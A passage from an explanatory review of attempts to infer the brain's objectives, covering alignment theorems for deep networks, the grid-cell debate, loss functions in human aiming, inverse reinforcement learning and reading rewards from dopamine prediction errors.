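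The constraint that firing rates can't be negative can also determine what individual neurons respond to. Similarities alone can't, because rotating all the responses together preserves every dot product. Suppose two neurons respond to two pictures with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these responses by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is impossible because one rate is negative. The only change allowed is swapping the neurons. If the responses are (2, 1) and (1, 2), however, a rotation by 20 degrees keeps every rate positive and produces two neurons with different tuning. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the tuning is unique whenever the neurons' response patterns differ enough, in a precise geometric sense.

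This is good news for neuroscientists who study single neurons, but it mostly strengthens the reasoning from task to activity. The paper says that representation and function are tightly coupled provided that researchers have correctly framed the computation and its constraints, but someone looking for the brain's objective doesn't know the computation yet.

### Contravariance Theory

Yamins and Nayebi prove their theorems for deep networks with thresholds, which are closer to the ones researchers compare with cortex. They call two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's responses into the other's. The networks are *strongly aligned* if their individual units correspond, apart from order and scale. The two networks in the table are strongly aligned, since one unit is just four times larger. If Q had mixed the units, they would be only weakly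 aligned.

In the theory, a unit is *used* if the task's inputs push it across its threshold and its response has some weight in the next layer. A task is *harder* for a layer the more used units the layer needs to reach a given error. A layer is *minimal* if it has no redundant units, such as duplicates.

The weak–strong theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. When the input crosses a unit's threshold, the unit's response bends sharply, and that bend carries through to the next layer. A linear map can tilt or stretch the bend but can't remove it. For the networks to be aligned, their bends must coincide, so the units they use must correspond one to one. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% of the units match.

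The zippering theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. If the layers are minimal, then for all but a vanishingly rare set of weights, the units must also match at each earlier layer in turn. The name comes from an effect that Thobani and colleagues observed in copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. At each layer, the copies' responses were almost linearly related before the threshold step, diverged after it, and came back together at the next layer.

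Real networks never align exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of their results. If the mismatch at the last layer is small, they can bound the share of mismatched units in earlier layers, but the bound gets looser with each layer back. If the mismatch can at most double at each step, the bound grows fourfold per layer, or 64-fold over three layers. They leave calculating the real growth rates for standard networks to future work.

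Nobody has shown that brains are minimal, either. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimality because it saves energy. Results from Braun and colleagues offer some support, since their networks with redundant units lost accuracy faster than compact ones when noise disturbed the weights. Learning might also tend to lead networks into the rare cases where the zippering theorem fails, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this.

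Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems do little to recover an *unknown* objective. They explain why two networks whose last layers agree also agree in their earlier layers. Inferring a task from a representation would require knowing that networks with different tasks end up with different representations, which neither theorem establishes. The theorems could help eliminate candidates, because if a trained network and a brain pathway both met the conditions but their earlier stages didn't match, their final stages couldn't match either. A good match would not confirm a candidate in the same way.

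Some evidence suggests that networks trained on different tasks also converge to some extent. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024 after finding similarities between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, perhaps because both kinds of data reflect the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less convergence between different tasks than between solutions to the same task. If they are right, the degree of match would provide some information about the objective. But nobody has shown how large the gap is, and the tied scores of different objectives in vision and language suggest that current scores are not precise enough to detect it.

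### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have argued about this kind of inference most openly over grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor. The cells seem to help with *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. From 2018 on, several groups trained networks to path-integrate and reported that units resembling grid cells emerged. The right training task seemed to be enough to produce this distinctive code.

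Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks. Each received the velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to estimate the animal's position. Most learned to estimate it to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one of its units scored above a threshold.

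Whether grids appeared depended on the format of the network's position output. Networks that output coordinates almost never developed grids, and neither did networks that output the activity of simulated *place cells* with simple bell-shaped responses. (A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot.) Grids appeared when the researchers used place cells that were active near their preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it. The width of this pattern builds a characteristic spacing into the outputs that the network has to learn, and the spacing of the grids followed it. Real place cells show no such ring, the areas where they fire vary in size, and many fire in several places. When the simulated place cells varied in the same way, the networks still tracked position well but did not form grids.

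Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defended the earlier results in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, which gives a mathematical theory of when grids form. By their account, the suppressive ring favours patterns with a particular spacing, and positive firing rates make those patterns hexagonal. They confirmed this in three kinds of network. One of the three developed hexagonal grids without path-integrating, so an objective that involves no navigation can still produce a code that the brain uses to navigate.

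Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and published code in which bell-shaped place cells did produce lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that they objected to building the desired answer into the target. They also found that the new code's lattices were square and depended on *dropout*, which randomly silenced each unit half the time during training. When they reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the networks tracked position as well as before.

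Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the whole literature and find more agreement than the exchange suggests. They don't think sensitivity to parameters is a fatal objection, since the brain could use the right parameters. They take the missing suppressive ring more seriously. They also want a theory to explain more than the hexagonal pattern. Real grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted from cell to cell but never rotated. An animal has a handful of modules with different spacings.

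These further facts help to choose between objectives. A model that only has to encode position efficiently can produce hexagons, but their orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart. The orientations line up if the model must also path-integrate. Several modules emerge only when the objective also rewards codes that a nonlinear decoder can read. Dorrell and Whittington know of two models that derive several modules as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer's. They conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits such as low, positive firing rates.

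Trained networks still differ from the brain in how they track position. In standard networks, units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the network can track position without its grid cells. In the brain, cells tuned to both the grid and the animal's direction appear to update the position signal, and estimates of their connections are consistent with that role. A network can therefore have realistic grid cells that don't do the path integration it was trained for.

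High scores on neural data did not reveal these problems. An earlier study had found that such networks predicted activity in mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as activity from other mice did, even though, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the networks form few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored well because their activity varies along many independent dimensions, which gives a regression more signals to combine. Networks with more dimensions did score higher, but Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this evidence was preliminary. Yamins and Nayebi reject this as a general explanation for the success of trained networks, because successive layers tend to match successive brain areas in the right order, which extra dimensions alone wouldn't produce.

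### Ways to break the ties

Mineault and colleagues suggest several ways to distinguish objectives that fit the data equally well, one of which is to choose better stimuli. Researchers collected many of the standard datasets more than a decade ago for other purposes, and two models may make the same predictions for nearly all the pictures in them. Pictures for which the models predict different responses are far more informative. In closed-loop experiments, researchers use a model to design each new stimulus based on the neurons' responses so far. They have already used this approach to create images that push neural activity in a chosen direction. This is a demanding test of a model's predictions, but two models with different objectives could both pass it if they make the same predictions for those images.

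Stricter comparisons may also help. Thobani and colleagues propose comparing models with brains using only the kinds of mapping needed to predict one animal's neurons from another's, and testing the prediction in both directions. In simulations, they undid the threshold step, applied a linear map and then restored the threshold. This predicted responses and distinguished layers better than ordinary regression did. In real recordings, their approach separated brain areas and favoured topographic networks, in which units with similar responses lie close together. So far it has been more useful for identifying areas and types of threshold than objectives.

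Researchers could also test a wider range of objectives. Mineault and colleagues point out that researchers rarely combine biologically inspired ingredients such as sparse activity, predictive coding and blurry training images. They suggest searching over loss functions automatically, using small training runs to predict the results of large ones. The grid-cell work is encouraging because changing the coding objective produced the multiple modules that earlier models lacked.

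Yamins and Nayebi recommend that experimenters use harder and more natural tasks, since simple laboratory tasks allow too many solutions. In a study they cite, Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more alike, even as their weights became more different. A researcher who uses harder tasks is therefore less likely to reject the right objective because her network happened to find a different solution than the brain did. Harder tasks are less helpful for detecting a wrong objective that leads to the same features as the right one.

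Causal experiments provide evidence that is unavailable from comparing activity. Mineault and colleagues cite fly studies that combined task-driven networks with direct manipulation of neurons to estimate every processing stage behind particular behaviours. A wiring diagram of the whole fly brain made some of this possible, but no equivalent existed for mammals when Mineault and colleagues wrote. In the most precise grid-cell experiment that Dorrell and Whittington discuss, Gil and colleagues removed a type of glutamate receptor from the region around the cells. This disrupted the grid cells but spared other cells tuned to space, and the animals became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong, but Sorscher and colleagues had earlier cited the same experiment and warned that grid cells are hard to separate cleanly from their neighbours.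 Even a clean result would show only that the animal needs grid cells to path-integrate, and some other pressure could still be responsible for their hexagonal pattern.

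## Can rewards be inferred from behaviour alone?

Researchers can also look for the brain's objectives in behaviour, without recording from neurons. If people act to do well by some measure, their choices are evidence of what that measure is. This approach has worked best on the narrow question of how much worse it is to miss a target by three centimetres than by one.

### How people penalise aiming errors

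In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people point at a target while a computer added random errors to the position they saw. The errors were skewed, with many small ones on one side and a few large ones on the other. The best place to aim is the same under most loss functions when errors are symmetrical, but depends on the loss function when they are skewed, so a person's aim under skewed errors gives some information about their loss function.

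Suppose that on five typical tries the cursor appears 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 cm to the right of where a person points. To get as many exact hits as possible, she should point straight at the target. To minimise the total distance from the target, she should point 1 cm to its left, so that the median cursor position falls on the target. To minimise the total *squared* distance, she should point 2 cm to the left, because squaring gives the 7 cm error much more weight.

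Körding and Wolpert varied the skew, measured how far people shifted their aim, and calculated which loss would make those shifts the best possible. A loss equal to the error raised to the power 1.67 fitted well. Under that loss, the best shift in the example is about 1.7 cm. The fitted loss rises more slowly than a squared loss because people made less allowance for the rare large misses than someone with a squared loss would. A 3 cm miss is about 6.3 times as bad as a 1 cm miss under the fitted loss, compared with 9 times under a squared loss.

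An upside-down bell curve about 2 cm wide also fitted well. With this curve, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error for small errors, then flattens out, so all large misses are about equally bad. The curve nearly matches the power function up to 3 cm, the largest error in the experiment, but the two diverge beyond that. A 17 cm miss is 8.5 times as bad as a 1 cm miss under the bell curve, and more than 100 times as bad under the power function.

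Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, therefore repeated the experiment with larger errors. Twenty-four people followed a moving target with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. This form of control is much noisier, and errors reached 17 cm. The best-fitting power was 1.69, almost the same as before. The bell curve could also fit the new data, but only if its width grew from 2 cm to about 17 cm. This favours the power function as a general description.

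The inferred loss also depends on the feedback people get. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who saw where the cursor landed minimised approximately the squared error, while people who learned only whether they had hit the target aimed for the most hits. Those who got both kinds of feedback still minimised the squared error, so they kept missing the target even though each hit earned them money. An experimenter who had watched only one of these groups would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

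### Inverse reinforcement learning

Pointing is an unusually easy case, because each act has an immediate result and the experimenter controls the noise. Most behaviour consists of long sequences of acts, in which any reward for an act comes later, if at all. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for this harder case under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is known and the problem is to find good behaviour. The value of taking action a in situation s is

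Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here r is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount on later rewards is γ, a number below 1, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for an r that makes the observed behaviour optimal, meaning that in every situation the observed action has a Q at least as high as any alternative.

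If the reward is zero for everything, all actions tie, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

Real people and animals don't choose the best action every time. *Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for this by assuming that better actions are merely more likely:

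π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s, and the sum runs over all the available actions. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. In this version, V(s) is the logarithm of the same sum, log Σ exp Q(s, a′), instead of the value of the single best action. The algorithm then searches for the reward that makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

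*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists independently arrived at nearly the same formulas. Economists estimate people's preferences to predict behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, so past data contain little information about what buyers would do if the government cut them. Researchers estimated buyers' preferences and then simulated the cut. An AI that acted on human values would also need to extrapolate to new conditions, and its extrapolations can be wrong even when the inferred reward fits every past choice.

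### Different rewards behind the same choices

Suppose a mouse has two levers. The first produces a click and a drop of water, and the second does nothing. One hypothesis is that a drop is worth 2 to the mouse and a click is worth 0, and another is that a drop is worth 0.5 and a click is worth 1.5. An experimenter then adds a third lever, which delivers two drops without a click.

| Lever | Result | Value if only water matters | Value if the click matters more |
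|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Click and one drop | 2 | 2 |
| Dead | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| New | Two drops, no click | 4 | 1 |

With only the first two levers, both hypotheses predict that the mouse will choose the old lever 88% of the time. Once the third lever is added, the water hypothesis predicts that the mouse will choose it 87% of the time, and the click hypothesis only 24%. A machine using the wrong hypothesis could therefore predict choices between the first two levers as well as one using the right hypothesis, and still install the wrong lever.

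The third lever also solves the problem, because the mouse's response to it shows which hypothesis is right. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if an observer can watch an optimal agent while varying how its environment works in every possible way, the observer can determine the agent's reward except for an added constant and its overall scale, neither of which affects which action is best. Researchers cannot vary people's lives this freely.

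*Potential-based shaping* is a different way for rewards to hide behind behaviour. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every situation and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the mouse gets 0 for pressing the lever and 1 for drinking one step later. With γ = 0.9, the sequence is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now suppose the moment after the click has a potential of 1 and every other moment has a potential of 0. Pressing earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and drinking earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The sequence is still worth 0.9, but all the reward now comes from the click and none from the water. If the mouse walks away after the click, it gets −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the 0.9 from pressing. Pressing and then walking away is therefore worth 0, as it was under the original reward.

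The agent gains a situation's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. All plans that begin in the same place therefore change in value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. It doesn't change the probabilities in the maximum-entropy formula either, because it adds the same amount to every Q in a situation, and that amount cancels out.

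This ambiguity is mostly harmless for an engineer, as long as the reward depends on the outcome of each action. If she stores only a number for each action, such as 0.9 for pressing a lever, her agent will keep pressing the lever after it breaks. The ambiguity is worse for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether water or the click is the primary reward, because in this example both hypotheses predict the same behaviour no matter what the levers do.

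### Preferences or mistakes?

All these methods assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its rewards. Suppose a man who has talked for years about giving up smoking lights a cigarette. He may want the cigarette and be acting sensibly, or he may want to stop and be acting against his own goal. A machine that is supposed to help him should do opposite things in the two cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which converts rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot identify R. The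 proof is almost trivial, because one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

A machine that guesses the wrong reward function could perform very badly. Regret is the difference between the value an agent could have obtained and the value it did obtain. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

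Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, although that is how scientists usually choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through a set of points. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, or that whatever he does at each moment is exactly what he wants most.

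A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate desire from error in each choice. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price came from the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information isn't in the behaviour, since judgements of what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and even in the same person from day to day. They offer this part as a conjecture.

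The mathematical argument is stronger for reversed preferences. A person who wants R and pursues it in a normal human way behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −R, and reliably does the reverse of what would achieve −R. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so a preference for short programs barely distinguishes the two.

Nobody believes in the reversed person, and we can rule him out by assuming that people achieve what they want more often than they achieve the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann accept assumptions of this kind, which they call *normative assumptions*, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the observations. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Evolution might be another source, since a planner that served an animal's rewards badly would not have lasted.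 Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea, in which apparent biases were good uses of limited brainpower in ancestral conditions. They think it would be extremely hard to carry out, and they point out that human goals differ from evolution's.

Even with the modest assumption, we can't tell what the smoker wants. Recordings from his brain might help, for instance by showing whether the sight of a cigarette activates the same circuits as food does. But someone would still have to decide whether activity in those circuits is what "wanting" means, and whether his resolution to quit counts for more than his craving.

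### How accurate does the model of people have to be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how wrong an inferred reward could be if the assumed model of how people choose is slightly wrong. They assume that the correct model would single out the true reward, so they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

They describe the reward by a list of numbers, θ, and measure the gap between the model and the person with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to every action. Their first result applies when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any data and any gap, however small, they can construct a person who stays within that gap in every situation but whose behaviour leads the engineer to a badly wrong θ, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

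The construction is peculiar, though. It changes the person's probabilities only at the precise actions in the data. If the data show someone steering at 12.3 degrees, this person might favour exactly 12.3 while almost never choosing 12.2 or 12.4. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to turn up in practice, and they prove a much better result for people who behave more smoothly:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average gap.

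The constant c reflects how precisely the choices identify one reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward grows can't become attractive again as the reward grows further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch back to vanilla. With c = 1 and an average gap of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Because the error is squared, making the model 100 times as accurate lowers the bound on the typical error only 10-fold. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so it can't be taken for granted.

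They tested the idea on simulated agents with known biases and on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The only unknown in the reward was the pad's horizontal position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a model that assumed expert piloting put the pad in the wrong place. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers shifted the model from expert piloting towards an imitation of the real players.

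This is a reasonable answer to the fear that any imperfection in a model of people would be fatal. But the experiment had only one unknown number, and the researchers could check it because they knew where the pad was. When nobody knows the right answer, a model that predicts behaviour better hasn't necessarily separated wants from mistakes correctly. Hong and colleagues cite work by Rohin Shah and others, who tried to learn people's biases and rewards together from similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

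### Rewards recovered from animals

Neuroscientists have applied these methods to animals whose needs they partly control. The standard version looks for a single reward function, which poorly suits a mouse that drinks, goes home and then wanders. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used a model that switches between reward functions. They used recordings of ten thirsty mice that each spent seven hours in a dark maze of 127 positions. One position supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds.

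The method starts with rough guesses at several reward functions and a small network that estimates which reward is active from the mouse's recent path. Suppose the network gives seeking water a 60% chance and going home 40%, and the mouse's next move has a probability of 0.2 if it is seeking water and 0.7 if it is going home. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for water and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for home, so the chance that the mouse is going home rises to 0.28 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 70%. The method does this for every step, refits each reward to the steps it probably explains, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

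With three rewards, one recovered map pointed towards the water, one towards the entrance, and one in no particular direction. Sheng and colleagues interpret these as seeking water, going home and exploring. On paths not used to fit the method, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching method (a perfect prediction would score 0). To represent memory, the earlier method treated each combination of recent positions as a separate situation, so using two positions turned 127 situations into 16,129.

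The water reward mainly confirms that the method works, since the experimenters had made the mice thirsty. Exploration is harder to interpret because it might reflect curiosity or just account for the moves that the other two rewards don't explain. The researchers also chose the number of rewards, and the fit improved as they allowed more, levelling off at about four.

Discrete switching is an assumption, and Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, instead describe behaviour as a changing blend of components. For example, a mouse grooming its side might combine grooming and turning components. They fitted this model to mice in a maze and to mice moving freely, but their method for calculating rewards is practical only with a finite set of situations and actions. They checked it on a simulated grid with nine known rewards.

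Experimenters can also guess an animal's reward, train an artificial agent on it, and check whether the agent behaves like the animal. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Of Mice and Machines* with eight mice in an arena about 2.75 metres across. The thirsty mice had to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air. The simulated agents received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a blast. The agents succeeded nearly as often as the mice, on about 80% of runs compared with 86%, but they moved differently. The mice visited 77% of the arena, often keeping to the walls and pausing at the entrance, while the agents took direct routes and visited 21%. The places they visited overlapped by 20.9%.

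Han and colleagues raised the overlap to 86.1% by multiplying the penalties in the agents' memories of bad experiences by 200 and making the agents avoid actions with uncertain outcomes. These changes could mean that mice hate air blasts far more than the original reward implied, or equally that they dislike them moderately but learn from them disproportionately. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a real animal, because the mice's preferences and their planner could each explain the behaviour.

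Rewards are harder to infer when other animals are present, because an animal's choice also depends on what it expects them to do. Suppose two animals split the food equally at any patch they both visit, and the two patches hold 4 and 3 units. An animal that is 90% sure its rival will go to the larger patch can expect 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 units at the larger patch and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85 at the smaller one. It goes to the smaller patch to get more food, but an observer who ignored its expectations might conclude that it dislikes company.

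Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, deal with this by averaging the value of each animal's actions over the likely actions of the others. They applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together. The inferred rewards differed between leaders and followers, and depended on both location and the other animals. Many sets of rewards could explain the same interactions, so they look for one compatible with the behaviour and do not claim that it is the true one.

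In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters for the routes that people prefer, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%, so the method recovered real human preferences well enough to be useful. But inference is easier in this setting because a road map lists nearly every option a driver has, and the driver's destination is known.

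Nobody has a comparable map for loyalty or shame. Even a crude description of someone's social life, with ten features at ten levels each, allows ten billion possible situations, and researchers will never observe most of them. People also act on memories and imagined futures that no camera records. In such cases, researchers can use behaviour to rule out some accounts of what people want, but to choose among the rest they will need evidence from inside the brain, such as dopamine signals, and agreement on what counts as a mistake.

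## Can rewards be read from dopamine signals?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to change how other neurons respond and learn. The dopamine neurons relevant here lie in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. Researchers linked these neurons with reward long before they had an equation to describe what the neurons do. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways, often choosing this over food or sex, and cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effects.

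The equation came from machine learning and includes the reward as one of its terms, so Mineault and colleagues hope to calculate backwards from dopamine to the brain's reward function. The algebra takes one line, but it needs numbers that are hard to get.

### Temporal-difference learning

A learner that wanted to check a value directly would have to wait for every future reward to arrive and remember which forecasts to correct. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, avoids the wait by checking each forecast against the next one. If an animal moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, its reward prediction error is

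δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the animal's current estimate of value and γ is the discount. The animal then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose a monkey sees a light and gets a drop of juice one step later. The juice is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the monkey corrects half of each prediction error. The light comes rarely and without warning, so we can treat the value of the moment before the light as zero.

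| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

With practice, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that the firing of dopamine neurons shifts in much the same way. In the recordings they describe, monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal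 rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room changed at that moment, so the drop must have depended on a learned expectation about timing.

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded similarly to a small piece of apple and a drop of juice, but puffs of air or drops of salt water did not set off the same bursts.

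In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write that the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Causal evidence comes from experiments on how rats learn about new cues. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues showed that rats do learn about the added cue if an experimenter stimulates their dopamine neurons, which suggests that a burst of dopamine can act as a prediction error.

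### Running the equation backwards

Rearranging the equation to find the reward gives

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s).

Suppose a dopamine recording gives a prediction error of 0.3, γ is 0.9, and a researcher has good reason to think that V(s) is 2. If she believes that V(s′) is 3, she will calculate a reward of 0.3 − 2.7 + 2 = −0.4 and conclude that the animal went through something mildly unpleasant to reach a better situation. If she believes that V(s′) is 2, she will calculate a reward of 0.3 − 1.8 + 2 = 0.5 and conclude that the same step was pleasant. A modest mistake about V(s′) can therefore lead her to infer a punishment from the same recording when the animal actually received a reward.

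A researcher trying to infer rewards from dopamine prediction errors can't look up the values that go into those errors. The values are the animal's predictions of the same rewards, so she has to estimate both together. Even a complete record of the animal's past rewards would not give her the values. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rat dopamine neurons also respond to the value of cues that have never come with a reward, a value the rats had inferred from other things they knew.

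Rewards are hard to infer from the dopamine signals of a well-trained animal. In the fourth row of the table, the juice arrives and the error is zero. The equation still returns the correct reward of 1, but that number comes entirely from the value the researcher assumed for the light. The burst at the light contains some information, since it would be larger for better juice. However, a monkey that liked the light itself and didn't care about juice could produce the same burst. Withholding the juice would help to tell the two monkeys apart, because only the one that expected something good would show a dip. With enough practice, even the burst at the light disappears. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* cites a study by Ljungberg and colleagues in which this took monkeys about 30,000 movements.

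The equation is easiest to use when a reward is a complete surprise and leads to nothing else, because the two value terms then nearly cancel and the error is roughly the reward. An unexpected drop of juice comes close to meeting these conditions, but a friend's approval doesn't, because people partly expect it and value it partly for what may follow.

Wrong values matter less if the aim is only to reproduce behaviour. If the researcher's estimate for each situation is off by a fixed amount e(s), her inferred reward is off by e(s) − γe(s′). This is an example of potential-based shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves the best behaviour the same. She could even assume that every value is zero, in which case the inferred reward is just the dopamine error. As long as the animal's own values stay fixed, a machine rewarded with those errors would have the same best behaviour as one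 given the real rewards.

This only works if the designer copies the whole set of rewards, which Mineault and colleagues do not propose. In the trained monkey, the error-based reward is 0.9 for the light and 0 for the juice, so deleting the reward for juice would change nothing, and the machine would keep working for the light.

### Two attempts with mice

The closest attempts so far do not carry out this subtraction. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) treated dopamine as if it were the reward. They recorded it in the dorsolateral striatum, an area that helps put movements together, while mice wandered an empty arena in the dark with no food or task. Software divided the mice's behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as a turn or a bout of grooming, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. Dopamine rose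 during nearly every syllable, by about as much as when a mouse found an unexpected chocolate chip. When a syllable coincided with a large rise, the mouse used it more over the next several minutes.

To test whether dopamine was the cause, the researchers used light to release a natural amount of it each time a mouse performed a chosen syllable. Some mice began to use that syllable more, and continued to do so after the stimulation stopped. The researchers then trained a simulated agent that chose each syllable based on the previous one, with the recorded dopamine as its reward. The agent learned sequences similar to those of real mice. The match was best when dopamine also made the agent's next few choices more random, as it seemed to do in the mice.

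This is impressive because the researchers never had to guess what the mice wanted. But the agent's reward was a set of measurements, not the rule that produced them, so researchers can't use it to predict what a mouse would find rewarding in a different arena. It is also unknown what causes the rises. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that they might come from the motor system's plans, or from surprise about the mouse's own actions or sensations. They also consider whether the rises are random fluctuations that the brain mistakes for reward. If so, there would be no underlying drive to copy, but they think this is unlikely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way during each session.

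Markowitz and colleagues add that some models in which dopamine is a prediction error also fit their data. The shaping argument makes this less surprising, since rewards and the errors derived from them can favour the same behaviour.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the opposite direction on the same data. They inferred rewards from 159 sequences of syllables, without using the dopamine recordings, and then compared the inferred rewards with the dopamine. Because dopamine varies a good deal even when a mouse makes the same transition between syllables, they inferred a spread of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number. Most inverse reinforcement learning compares the animal's behaviour with the alternatives only by *average* reward. Wu and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the animal's behaviour should be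 at least as likely as the alternatives to exceed any given total reward, and their method looks for rewards that come as close as possible to meeting it.

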